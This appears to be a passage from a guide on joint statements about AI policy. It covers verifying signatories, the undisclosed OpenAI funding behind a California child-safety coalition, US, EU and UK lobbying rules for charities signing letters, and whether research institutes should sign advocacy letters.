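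Organisers can verify employment by sending a link to a company email address or by asking for a photograph of a staff badge. The email is quick, but an employer that monitors its own systems may see it. A photograph avoids those systems but leaves the organisers with a file that could end someone's career if it leaked. They can reduce this risk by letting only one or two people see the evidence, removing duplicate signatures promptly and then deleting the evidence. They should also publish separate totals for named and anonymous signatories, because readers can check with the named ones but have to trust the organisers about the rest.

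Organisations need a different kind of check, because a genuine employee may have no authority to sign on their behalf. The convener can ask for the name and position of the person who approved the signature, then send the final text to an address listed on the organisation's public website. A reply from a second person there is strong evidence that the organisation knows what it has signed. Checking twenty organisations this way might take a day, which is much less painful than removing a name after publication.

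### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

These checks protect readers and conveners, but not groups that sign without knowing who invited them, as several child-safety groups did in California in early 2026.

The dispute began with a bill on children and AI that Common Sense Media co-sponsored. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The two sides then prepared rival ballot initiatives, which put proposed laws directly to voters. On 9 January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI had merged their initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, given parents more control and banned advertising aimed at children.

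OpenAI's support for the measure was therefore public from the beginning, and its link to the coalition that promoted the measure was on record for anyone who knew where to look. On 22 January an OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, signed OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California campaign disclosure form. The committee's name on the form includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI".

The invitations were much less clear about OpenAI's role. Nearly everything known about them comes from an investigation by the San Francisco Standard, which other outlets summarised, most fully Zukas (2026) in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit*. In February, emails to child-safety groups described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense", and OpenAI's name appeared only in the legally required small print on an attached flyer. The campaign then moved from the ballot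 to the legislature. In March, its public affairs firms asked groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety" without naming OpenAI at all. The coalition's home page and member list did not name OpenAI either.

Zukas writes for a company that sells VPNs, which people can use to get around age checks, so the company has an interest in the subject. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* repeats the account of the emails and the website but relies on the same investigation. The Standard described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported in January that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the act, though it is unclear how much of this reached the coalition.

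The groups learned of the coalition's connection to OpenAI in different ways. One told the Standard that it first heard of the connection when the reporter called. The leader of another learned of it only after the coalition's public announcement, according to The News International's *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure*. Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* reports that the connection emerged when groups began to challenge the initiative they had agreed to support. These accounts may all be true of different groups.

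The coalition listed fourteen organisations when it went public on 17 March, and two of them resigned over OpenAI's role. Josh Golin, executive director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had declined to join after discovering OpenAI's role. He said he did not want the company "to write their own rules for how they interact with children". One non-profit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and called the coalition's emails "pretty misleading", but did not accuse it of lying.

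That judgement seems fair. OpenAI had announced its support for the act and its lawyers had filed the required form, so its involvement was not strictly secret. But a busy charity director reads the email and perhaps the website, and neither mentioned OpenAI's involvement, the fact most likely to change the director's answer. News coverage could also mislead. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a local television report, describes OpenAI as "joining forces with" the coalition, as if the coalition had existed independently. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, told the Standard that the website met the classic definition of *astroturfing*, presenting a campaign that a company or political group pays for as a spontaneous public movement.

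The omission mattered because other groups strongly opposed OpenAI's initiative. In the same month, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined child-safety advocates in a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw it. They objected that it would limit families' ability to sue and would let companies write the rules for harms they had caused. The Standard described the March principles as vague and fairly uncontroversial, so a group could agree with all of them and still refuse to help OpenAI look popular while the company was negotiating with legislators over liability.

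The coalition may also have overstated its political support. Its emails named some state assembly members' offices as collaborators, but the members told the Standard they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

Both Zukas and Gizmodo also suspect a private motive, because Sam Altman has a leading role in another company that sells age-verification technology. This is a conflict of interest worth disclosing, but neither article has evidence that it influenced OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had a simpler motive, which was to get a law it could accept.

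OpenAI and coalition members answered the criticism by saying they were "fighting for the strongest child AI safety law in the nation", The News International reported. This defends the campaign's purpose but does not answer the complaint about the invitations. Two months later, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI called on advocacy groups to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid astroturfing. It promised to argue for its own policies "directly, transparently, and in our own name", but did not mention the coalition. It also wrote that, unlike many technology companies, it had not funded existing political action committees to shape the debate on AI. Zukas calls the coalition a political action committee. OpenAI may have meant only committees founded by others, or those that support candidates, but a group that had received the March emails could reasonably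 have wanted an explanation.

### Suspicions about the critics' money

OpenAI had earlier asked whether its own critics had hidden funders. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, the company subpoenaed Encode, CANI and several other small groups that objected to its move towards a for-profit structure. Ann O'Leary, the lawyer who signed the coalition's disclosure form, explained that the main aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations", and whether their backers held stakes in competing companies.

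It is reasonable to ask who funds Encode. Elon Musk funded the Future of Life Institute and signed its pause letter, and then, as Dawn pointed out, founded the AI company xAI. A competitor could benefit from a campaign against OpenAI even if everyone in the campaign was sincere. Encode also helps organise joint statements, including *Pacing the Frontier*, so the people it invites have reason to care about its funding.

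But the published evidence for OpenAI's suspicion is weak. One of its clues was that the chair of CANI lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. The Decoder reported that the elderly owners said the street was once called Tesla Street and that Musk knew nothing about it. The groups deny any ties to Musk or Meta. Nathan Calvin of Encode said OpenAI seemed unable to believe that Encode's staff "just, like, actually care about this".

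Using subpoenas to find out who backs a group can also deter criticism, because a small group may decide that criticising a large company isn't worth the legal bills. The subpoenas are among the things that have unsettled leaders of non-profits and foundations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. An advocacy group can avoid much of the argument about its backers by naming its large donors publicly and stating whether any of them has a stake in an AI company.

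People sometimes dispute whose money funds a group. OpenAI says that its president, Greg Brockman, supported the political group Leading the Future in a personal capacity and that the company does not direct it. But according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, Nathan Leamer, who runs the related group Build American AI, told a journalist in May that four entities were funding his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". Leamer may have been speaking loosely about Brockman's money. Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI is one of them.

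### What to disclose and what to ask

The California case suggests that conveners should put any fact that would make some recipients refuse in the body of the first email, including who started the statement, who wrote it, who is paying and what they stand to gain. A short, honest version of the March invitation could have read, "OpenAI pays for this coalition. We want the legislature to adopt rules similar to the ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed in January. Some child-safety groups oppose that measure because of its effect on lawsuits." Fewer groups would have accepted, but the ones that joined would have had no reason to resign.

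The convener should repeat these facts on the public website, because readers need them as much as signatories do. If its funder changes after people have signed, the convener should write to them again.

An invited group can protect itself with a few questions:

1. Who pays for this, including the staff and the public affairs firm? "Sponsored by Common Sense" was an incomplete answer.
2. Is the sponsor seeking money from companies that the policy would affect? A list of past donors won't show this. Transformer reported in the spring that Common Sense Media had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for $10 million a year to fund an institute on children and AI.
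3. Will you use our name to support a particular bill or ballot measure, now or later? General principles can become an argument for a specific law.
4. Where else will our name appear? The Future of Life Institute was running a large advertising campaign when it launched the Pro-Human declaration, and an endorser might not want to feature in the adverts.
5. Have the other supporters you mention confirmed their support? A call to one of the assembly offices would have been revealing.
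6. How do we withdraw, and how soon will you remove our name?

The group should check the answers itself where it can. In this case, searching California's campaign filings for the coalition's name would have revealed the sponsor in a few minutes. If a convener will not answer in writing, the group can decline without deciding whether anyone acted in bad faith.

### Four letters with few names in common

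Even conveners with nothing to hide often fail to reach each other's signatories. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four open letters on AI that appeared between July and October 2026. Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in the technology industry and co-leads the project behind one of the letters, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*. Its 84 signatories are mainly academics, civil society organisations and technical experts from the "global majority", a term for the countries outside the rich West. The other letters were *Pacing the Frontier*, which by then had 1,386 signatures from AI company employees, and two on independent evaluation of AI, one with about 200 signatures and the other with 141.

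All four letters respond at least partly to the speed of AI progress and treat independent oversight as essential, and three call for shared standards. Yet their organisers worked separately at about the same time, and relatively few people signed more than one. Pielemeier takes this as evidence of a "critical lack of stakeholder coordination" in the field.

Some of the separation was inevitable, because only employees of frontier AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, which excluded nearly all the signatories of the human rights letter. The two letters on evaluation are better evidence for Pielemeier's point, because they appeared a month apart and drew on much the same community of researchers and evaluators. Their organisers could at least have exchanged drafts and invited each other's signatories. A single letter might have been harder to agree on, since the four letters had different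 priorities and the human rights letter also covered social and economic inequality. Conveners who share most of their concerns can keep separate texts and still agree on one request to include in all of them.

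## When signing counts as lobbying

The same request can count as lobbying by one signatory but not by another. Suppose several organisations write to a government department asking for stricter tests of AI models. If the department could set those tests without new legislation, American tax law does not treat the letter as lobbying by a charity, but a separate American disclosure law may. If the department belongs to the European Commission, the EU's register of lobbyists covers the letter. The charity regulator in England and Wales would class it as political activity, which charities there are allowed to carry out.

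US tax law limits how much a charity may spend on lobbying. The US disclosure law and the EU register make lobbying public but don't limit it. Charity law in England and Wales mainly requires that the activity serve the charity's purposes. An ordinary charity can sign a joint letter under any of these rules.

### Direct and grassroots lobbying in US tax law

Many of the American research institutes that sign statements on AI are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which restricts their lobbying. A charity can choose to measure its lobbying by what it spends, a choice known as the 501(h) election, and the most exact definitions apply to charities that have made it. These definitions are in the eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, the federal regulation on the subject. A joint letter is *direct lobbying* if it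 meets three conditions:

- the signatories send it to a legislator, a legislator's staff or another official who may help formulate legislation (for such an official, only if the letter's principal purpose is to influence legislation);
- it refers to specific legislation;
- it reflects a view on that legislation.

A president or governor counts as a legislator when a charity asks them to sign or veto a bill, according to the National Alliance to End Homelessness' *Lobbying Legal Considerations* (2024).

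*Specific legislation* covers bills already before a legislature and any specific legislative proposal that the organisation supports or opposes. In one of the regulation's examples, an organisation notes that another state has passed a certain bill and argues that its own state should do the same. That is a specific proposal even though nobody has introduced a bill there. Alliance for Justice advises in *Power & Equity*, its guide for charities, that a proposal may qualify before anyone has written it down or fully worked it out.

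In another of the regulation's examples, a charity encourages people to send their legislators a coupon with the words "I support a drug-free America". This isn't lobbying, because people don't widely associate the phrase with any one of the many drug bills pending at the time. In a further example, a charity urges readers to tell Congress to pass the "President's plan for a drug-free America". This is lobbying, because people widely use the phrase for a particular bill, even though no bill has that name. Signing a statement can therefore count as lobbying even if the statement leaves out the bill number, as long as people widely associate its wording with a particular bill.

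Some AI letters are clearly lobbying. On 14 September 2026, Common Cause and others (2026) wrote to the Senate's leaders and the two senior members of its banking committee about section 10509 of the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act. The section would let financial firms obtain exemptions from existing laws for AI test projects, and the nine organisations objected that its guardrails were inadequate. The Center for Democracy and Technology announced in *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) that it had joined the American Civil Liberties Union and others in a second letter opposing the section. Both letters are direct lobbying because they were sent to legislators and took a position on a clause of a bill.

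*Grassroots lobbying* is an attempt to influence legislation through the public. The communication must refer to specific legislation, reflect a view on it and contain a call to action. The charity can make that call in four ways: by telling people to contact a legislator or official, by giving a legislator's contact details, by supplying a petition or similar material, or by identifying legislators who will vote on the bill as opposed, as undecided, as members of the relevant committee or as the reader's own representatives. Naming the main sponsor to identify the bill is not a call to action.

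A charity that has made the 501(h) election is not lobbying when it publishes an open letter that praises a named bill and recommends that Congress pass it, as long as the letter is addressed only to the public and contains no call to action. Adding a button for emailing senators would make it grassroots lobbying. Before signing, a charity should ask what the convener will put next to the letter on the website. Paid advertisements are riskier because stricter rules apply to them in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill.

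Collecting signatures can also be lobbying. If a charity recruits volunteers to gather names on a petition for a specific bill, the costs of recruiting and training them and printing the petition count as grassroots lobbying spending, but the volunteers' unpaid time does not.

Voters act as the legislature on a ballot measure, so asking them to support one is direct lobbying. The measure becomes specific legislation when its backers first circulate a petition for voters to sign. From then on, an American charity that publicly endorsed a measure like OpenAI and Common Sense Media's Parents & Kids Safe AI Act would be lobbying. Endorsing only the vague principles that OpenAI's coalition circulated in March probably would not have counted as lobbying.

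### What a charity can say without lobbying

A charity may recommend a bill in *nonpartisan analysis, study or research* without lobbying. The work must set out the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion, and the charity can't distribute it only to people on one side. In one eCFR example, a study finds a pesticide extremely harmful, calls a pending Senate bill an appropriate remedy and names undecided senators. The study is exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it told readers to write to those senators.

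A one-page joint letter will rarely qualify for the exemption, since it has little room for contrary evidence. A research institute's own report often qualifies, but the institute can lose the exemption through how it later uses the report. If it wrote the report mainly for a lobbying campaign and then mails it to thousands of people with a request to contact their legislators, any research costs it paid within the previous six months can count as grassroots spending. It can avoid this by first distributing the report to universities and newspapers, as it would with any other research. The rule on later use does not apply to direct lobbying, so attaching an old report to a letter to senators does not by itself turn the research into lobbying.

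The exception for *broad social, economic and similar problems* is more useful for declarations of principles. A charity may discuss the dangers of AI with legislators, even while a bill on the subject is pending, as long as it doesn't address the merits of a specific proposal or directly encourage people to act on legislation. Smaller exceptions cover technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing, and legislation that threatens the charity's existence, powers or tax status.

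Requests to government agencies often don't count as lobbying, because the tax rules concern legislation. For example, if a state has just passed a law on licensing day care, an organisation can send the responsible agency a detailed set of draft rules without lobbying. By the same reasoning, a charity could send the Commerce Department detailed testing standards for AI models once Congress had told the department to write them. Asking a senator to put the same standards into the bill would be lobbying.

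A treaty that needs the US Senate's consent counts as legislation once the president's representative begins to negotiate it. American charities that support the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would therefore have to reconsider whether their support counts as lobbying if the United States entered negotiations on such a treaty.

### How much a charity may spend

A charity that has made the 501(h) election may spend a share of its annual budget (its "exempt purpose expenditures", roughly what it spends on its charitable work) on lobbying. The share falls as the budget grows. The percentages below come from the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code*, and the right-hand column applies them to a research charity that spends $3 million a year.

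| Part of annual spending | Share allowed | Amount for a $3 million charity |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Everything above $1.5 million | 5% | $75,000 |
| **Total** | | **$300,000** |

The charity may spend up to a quarter of its $300,000 limit, or $75,000, on grassroots lobbying. If it does no grassroots lobbying, it may spend the full $300,000 on direct lobbying. The maximum limit for any charity is $1 million, which applies once it spends $17 million a year.

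Signing a letter uses very little of the limit. If staff spend 12 hours reading the text, discussing it and getting approval, at $90 an hour including overheads, the signature costs $1,080, or 0.36% of the limit. The charity could sign more than 270 such letters a year. If the letter counted as grassroots lobbying, it would use 1.44% of the smaller allowance. Convening a letter can use much more. An organisation whose staff spent 600 hours drafting the text, recruiting signatories and arranging meetings with senators would use $54,000, or 18% of its limit, before paying for publicity.

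If a charity exceeds the limit, it pays a 25% tax on the excess, according to the U.S. Code's *Tax on excess expenditures to influence legislation*. The charity in the table would owe $10,000 if it spent $340,000 on direct lobbying. It risks losing its tax exemption only if its lobbying spending exceeds either limit by 50% on average over four years, according to Alliance for Justice's *Grantees FAQ*. With a steady budget, that means spending about $450,000 a year in total or $112,500 on grassroots lobbying.

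A charity that has not made the election is subject to an older, vaguer test, under which lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of its activities. The Internal Revenue Service has never given a clear figure, but most tax advisers consider 3–5% of a charity's activities safe, according to Alliance for Justice. The older test covers more kinds of communication, so it can include an endorsement of a bill without a call to action, and it also counts unpaid work by volunteers. Signing is still allowed. In the guide's example, a charity that does not normally work on legislation signs a letter supporting food assistance in a farm bill. This is lobbying, but it takes far too little time to be substantial.

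Most charities, but not churches, can switch by sending the tax authority a short form, Form 5768, once. The switch applies from the first day of the financial year in which the charity files the form, so a charity that signs a letter in March can file in November of the same financial year and have the new rules cover the letter.

### Private foundations and action arms

A private foundation, whose money usually comes from one person, family or company, has no lobbying allowance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) classes anything a foundation spends on trying to influence legislation as a "taxable expenditure". The $1,080 cost of signing hardly matters to a research charity, but it could leave a foundation owing tax. Foundations can still publish nonpartisan analysis and discuss broad problems, so a declaration of principles is much easier for them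 to sign than a letter about a bill.

A foundation can fund charities that lobby. It cannot earmark a grant for lobbying, but it can give general support or pay for the part of a project that involves no lobbying. A foundation may therefore have supported a statement's convener for years without signing the statement, so its absence from the list of signatories is weak evidence that it disagrees.

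An action arm lets a charity get around the spending limit in the table. The arm has no such limit and may do some work for or against candidates, which a charity may not do at all. Its main disadvantage is that gifts to it generally aren't tax-deductible, so the money is harder to raise. The charity and its action arm may work together on legislation, but each needs records of who paid for what, and the charity's staff should leave a joint meeting if it turns to helping candidates.

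The action arms that signed the 16 September letter to the Senate may have done so because of the letter's legal status, or because they normally handle policy work. If a convener mistakenly lists the charity instead of its action arm, the cost could be recorded in the wrong organisation's accounts.

### The Lobbying Disclosure Act

The Lobbying Disclosure Act, a separate federal law, requires some organisations to register and to report their lobbying every quarter, but does not limit how much they do. Under the Act, a *lobbying contact* includes written communications on behalf of a client to members of Congress, their staff and certain senior executive officials. An organisation represented by its own employees is its own client. The contact can concern legislative proposals, regulations, executive orders or any other federal policy, according to the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure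 Act*. A letter to the White House about its AI security framework could therefore be a lobbying contact, although a charity would not count it as lobbying for tax purposes.

Few organisations will have to register because of one signature. An organisation that lobbies for itself must register only if it meets both of these conditions, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) sets out:

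- it has an employee who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their working time for it on lobbying activities over three months;
- its total lobbying expenses exceed, or it expects them to exceed, $16,000 in a quarter.

The threshold for a lobbying firm is lower, at $3,500 of income from a client in a quarter. Both amounts took effect in January 2025 and change with inflation every four years, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's registration thresholds increase for lobbyist employers and lobbying firms* (2025), so the next adjustment is due in 2029. The research charity's $1,080 is far below the threshold that applies to it. But if the charity has already registered for other reasons, it must include the cost of any lobbying in its quarterly report.

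The law also distinguishes between running a coalition and belonging to one. When a coalition hires lobbyists, the coalition is the client. Its registration must generally identify any member that contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter and actively helps to plan or direct it. The registration need not identify members that the coalition already lists on its public website, unless they largely control the lobbying. Taking a leading role in forming a temporary coalition counts as active participation. A member that only pays dues, or gives its opinion on the same terms as everyone else, is passive. Most ordinary signatories of a joint letter would therefore be passive, but the convener usually would not.

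### The EU's transparency register

The European Union's rules cover more kinds of activity than either American law. The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* governs the EU's transparency register, a public database of organisations that try to influence the EU. It applies to "interest representation", which means any activity intended to influence the making or implementation of EU policy or legislation. Article 3(2)(d) lists examples, including preparing or commissioning position papers, amendments and "open letters". A letter intended to influence EU policy is covered even if it mentions no particular bill and is sent only to newspapers.

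Registration is voluntary, but the institutions can make it a condition of access. European commissioners and their private offices may meet only registered organisations, according to the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, and anyone who wants to speak at a parliamentary committee's public hearing must also register. An unregistered group can still publish a letter to the Commission, but it can't meet a commissioner to follow up. The form takes about half an hour if the information is ready. The rules apply wherever an organisation is based, so an American institute that lobbies Brussels can also register.

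Article 4(1)(e) exempts people who act "in a strictly personal capacity and not in association with others". A professor who writes alone to a member of the European Parliament is outside the rules, but may lose the exemption by signing an open letter with a hundred colleagues, even if they all sign in a personal capacity. The EU Transparency Register covers individuals who associate to represent interests together, such as those in civil society movements. It is unclear whether a single signature is enough to "associate" someone with the other signatories.

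The agreement also leaves unclear how much a signatory has to do. Article 3 mentions preparing a letter, not signing one, but only as an example, and the general definition depends on the aim of influencing policy. An organisation that signs in order to change EU law probably fits that definition even if it did not help write the letter. If it acts only through a network, the agreement's preamble treats the activity as the network's, so small members do not have to register for a letter that appears in the network's name.

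### Campaigning by charities in the United Kingdom

In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, ten signatories asked the British prime minister to introduce an AI Bill based on human rights. They complained that the government had missed its 14 November deadline for answering a parliamentary committee's report on AI and human rights. They wanted the bill to impose duties on those who develop and use AI, ban technologies incompatible with human rights and create an independent oversight body. They also asked the government to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to allow no exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights.

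Some of the signatories, such as JUSTICE and Privacy International, are registered charities. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, defines *political activity* in its guide CC9 as trying to secure or oppose a change in the law or in the policies or decisions of a government or other public body, in Britain or abroad. Asking for an AI Bill fits this definition. Under the guide, a charity may engage in political activity to support its charitable purposes, but it may not have a political purpose, make political activity its sole and continuing activity, or support a political party.

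Under CC9, trustees have to decide whether the activity would help the charity achieve its purposes and whether the benefit justifies the cost and the risk to its reputation, rather than apply a formula like the American one. That should be easy for JUSTICE, which works on the legal system, when the letter asks for effective remedies against harmful AI decisions. A charity that runs animal shelters would find the connection harder to explain, even if signing took few resources.

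Signing would probably not put any of the ten on the UK's statutory register of lobbyists either. The register covers *consultant lobbyists*, which are businesses paid to communicate with ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of someone else. Organisations that write to the prime minister on their own behalf do not have to register, though an agency paid to write for them might. Separate rules on campaign spending apply before elections and could matter if a similar letter compared the parties during a campaign.

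It is less clear whether some of the signatures commit the organisation or only the person who signed. All ten signatories give a person's name, job and organisation, and they describe themselves as "organisations and experts". Gina Neff signed as executive director of a centre at the University of Cambridge, which doesn't necessarily mean that the university supports the bill. A charity's trustees would find it hard to approve a signature without knowing whether it was made on the charity's behalf.

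An American charity that signed the same letter would probably be lobbying directly. The prime minister helps formulate legislation, the letter mainly seeks a bill, and the signatories specify what that bill should contain. The US definition includes "similar legislative bodies" alongside Congress and state legislatures, and Alliance for Justice includes international legislation in its guide. If an American charity published a page like this, the petition link below the letter could also make it grassroots lobbying.

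### Classifying four texts

The table applies the most relevant rules to four joint statements. For the two American statements, it assumes the signatory is a charity that has made the 501(h) election.

| Text | Rules | Does signing count as lobbying? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | US tax law | Probably not | Some principles resemble legislative proposals |
| Letter to the Senate, 16 September 2026 | US tax law | Probably yes, as direct lobbying | Whether the demands refer to specific legislation |
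| Letter on Article 49(2) of the AI Act | EU transparency register | Yes for those who prepared it, probably for the others | Whether signing alone is enough |
| Open Rights Group letter | UK charity and lobbying law | It is political activity, but probably not registrable lobbying | Whether it serves each charity's purposes |

The Pro-Human declaration mostly discusses broad problems and has no bill attached. But one of its principles, such as criminal liability for executives, could count as a specific legislative proposal if a charity asked a senator for a law based on it. That request would then be lobbying, even if endorsing the declaration was not. A group that endorses a declaration should therefore keep track of how its staff use the text afterwards.

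The letter on Article 49(2) is the easiest of the four to connect to legislation. It asked EU legislators to keep companies' duty to register certain AI systems. An American charity that signed it would probably also have to count signing as direct lobbying, because the letter addressed the merits of a specific provision that legislators were considering changing.

The letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), is the hardest case. Senators received it, and its signatories plainly took a position, but the signatories referred only to "forthcoming AI governance legislation" and senators were considering more than one proposal. The day before, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. A charity could argue that the letter, like the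 "drug-free America" coupon, was a general appeal that did not single out any pending bill.

The stronger argument is that the signatories were responding to a particular negotiation. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a debate over letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A proposal can be specific without being written down. The demand about state laws comes closest to addressing a specific proposal, because it amounts to opposing the part of the draft that, as Stan reported, would have overridden those laws. The demand for independent evaluation is much less specific, since Congress could satisfy it in many ways.

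The law does not settle how much detail turns a demand into a proposal, so careful lawyers could disagree about this letter. The letter looks like a lobbying contact under the disclosure law, which doesn't require a specific bill. But that law exempts material that is "distributed and made available to the public". The letter was public but also had named recipients in the Senate, and it isn't obvious that publishing it is enough to exempt it.

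For a charity that has made the 501(h) election, the simplest course is to count the signature as lobbying and record the $1,080. A private foundation has no lobbying allowance to cover a mistake, so it should get legal advice before signing a letter like this one.

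## How a research organisation decides whether to sign

An organisation that can legally sign a letter still has to decide whether it should, and this is harder for a research body than for a campaign group. People expect a campaign group to take sides, and its supporters joined because it does. A research institute also needs to convince readers who don't share its opinions. If it reports that a new model can break into a company's network, a sceptical official has to believe it would have reported the opposite result just as readily. Once the institute has publicly asked for stricter rules, the official may suspect it was hoping for the alarming result.

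An institute can also be too cautious about signing. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI agents, describes its mission as publishing evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". If officials read such evidence and still don't know how to respond, an institute with that aim has a reason to recommend a response.

### The case for institutional neutrality

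*Institutional neutrality* means that an organisation takes no collective position on political questions and leaves its members free to take their own. The classic defence is the Kalven Report, which a University of Chicago committee wrote in 1967, when students were pressing American universities to take a stand on the Vietnam War. The committee argued that a university exists for teaching and research, which depend on people disagreeing freely. A collective position overrules the members who reject it and puts them at odds with their own institution whenever they speak. The committee therefore wanted criticism to come from individual professors and students, with the university as the "home and sponsor of critics". It allowed exceptions when outsiders threaten free inquiry and when the university has to manage its own affairs, such as its property.

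This argument suits a large scholarly society better than a small AI institute. The Association for Computational Linguistics has members around the world who joined to do research on language technology. Under its policy on political statements, it normally makes none. Its executive committee will consider an exception only if the statement directly relates to the association's purposes and concerns the policies of governments or organisations, not individual people. The committee also needs strong evidence that a large portion of the members want the statement and that it won't discourage others from taking part. An institute of thirty people who all took the job because they worry about AI has far fewer dissenting views to protect.

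Think tanks that avoid positions usually have their readers in mind. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a commentary by Ho, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) with a notice that Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy and that the views are the authors' own. More than a dozen researchers could therefore make an argument together without Carnegie having to agree with it. The Common Sense Institute's *Advocacy Policy* gives a reason for this kind of restraint, which is that research can stand on its own if the institute that produced it takes no position. (The institute is an American economic think tank, unrelated to Common Sense Media.)

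### The case against it

The same think tank's staff check that its research fits five guiding principles, one of which is free enterprise. A reader who favours strict regulation won't consider the research neutral just because it makes no recommendation. AI institutes also reveal something about their views by what they study, since few people would spend years measuring whether AI can escape human control unless they took the question seriously.

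Staying silent also has effects, because legislators write laws whether or not researchers contact them, and they still hear from companies and campaigners. Some think tanks endorse policies for this sort of reason. The Milken Institute, for example, publishes *Statements of Support* to amplify policies it endorses and to build alliances with other organisations.

Many people also believe that expertise carries a duty to warn. A toxicologist who finds lead in a town's water should tell the town, and a journal article is a poor way to do it. But the toxicologist may not know whether the town should replace its pipes or buy water from elsewhere. Similarly, an AI evaluator may know that a model's safeguards fail without knowing whether Congress should override state laws. The duty to warn is a good reason to publicise a finding, and perhaps to sign a statement about the danger, but it is a much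 weaker reason to sign a list of legislative demands.

For most AI institutes, a sensible default is probably not to sign a letter unless it concerns something they have studied. They can write down any exceptions before a letter arrives, which makes it harder to invent one later for a cause the staff like. The *Policy on Public Statements* of the UNC Program for Public Discourse, a university programme, sets out such an exception. The programme does not advance or oppose public policies, but it may respond to serious violations of the norms of democratic debate if both its faculty director and executive director approve the statement.

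### What AI research bodies have done

FAR.AI signed the Senate letter of 16 September 2026 as an organisation. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed as an individual, as did Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, and Girish Sastry of Guidelight, one of the two non-profits that helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter, as published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives no reasons for these choices, so readers can't tell from it whether the individuals' employers declined to sign, ran out of time or were never invited.

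METR's rules on commenting about AI companies would make some joint letters awkward to sign. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR tells staff to base any such comment only on public information and to make specific points instead of blanket statements. METR sometimes tests models before their release, and it restricts information about them to the researchers involved. The Senate letter includes a general complaint that AI companies have not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. If an organisation had tested such models, readers might take its signature, or a public refusal to sign, as a hint about what it had seen.

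Barnes, who founded METR, has written in a personal comment that she and many other researchers felt unable to share their criticisms of AI companies beyond a small circle. She thought the main causes were confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power and researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than advocates. A company might become less keen to collaborate with a critic or, more seriously, make life harder for the critic's colleagues. An organisation's silence may therefore come from principle, caution or both, and does not show that it has no criticisms.

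Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, allows itself more advocacy. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it concentrates on policy proposals that it can justify and that come from its own work. A demand for better tests of deceptive models would easily meet this standard, but a demand about state law probably would not.

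### Two letters on AI evaluation

Evaluators wrote their own letter two days after the one to the Senate. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is addressed mainly to AI companies, whose leaders had just called for *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work within a company and have access like that of its employees. The forum is a network of evaluation organisations, which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, founded and chairs. The signatories want every frontier AI company to embed evaluators on at least these conditions:

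- The company doesn't own or govern the evaluators, has no other significant business with them and never makes payment depend on what they find.
- It embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact only for limited reasons, such as security and privacy, and within a time limit.
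- The company doesn't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that they can expect to keep even after reaching them.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The signatories also want such conditions standardised and enforced, but they don't name a bill or ask a particular government to act. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported more than 100 signatories at publication, including Geoffrey Hinton. The number has since passed 200, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

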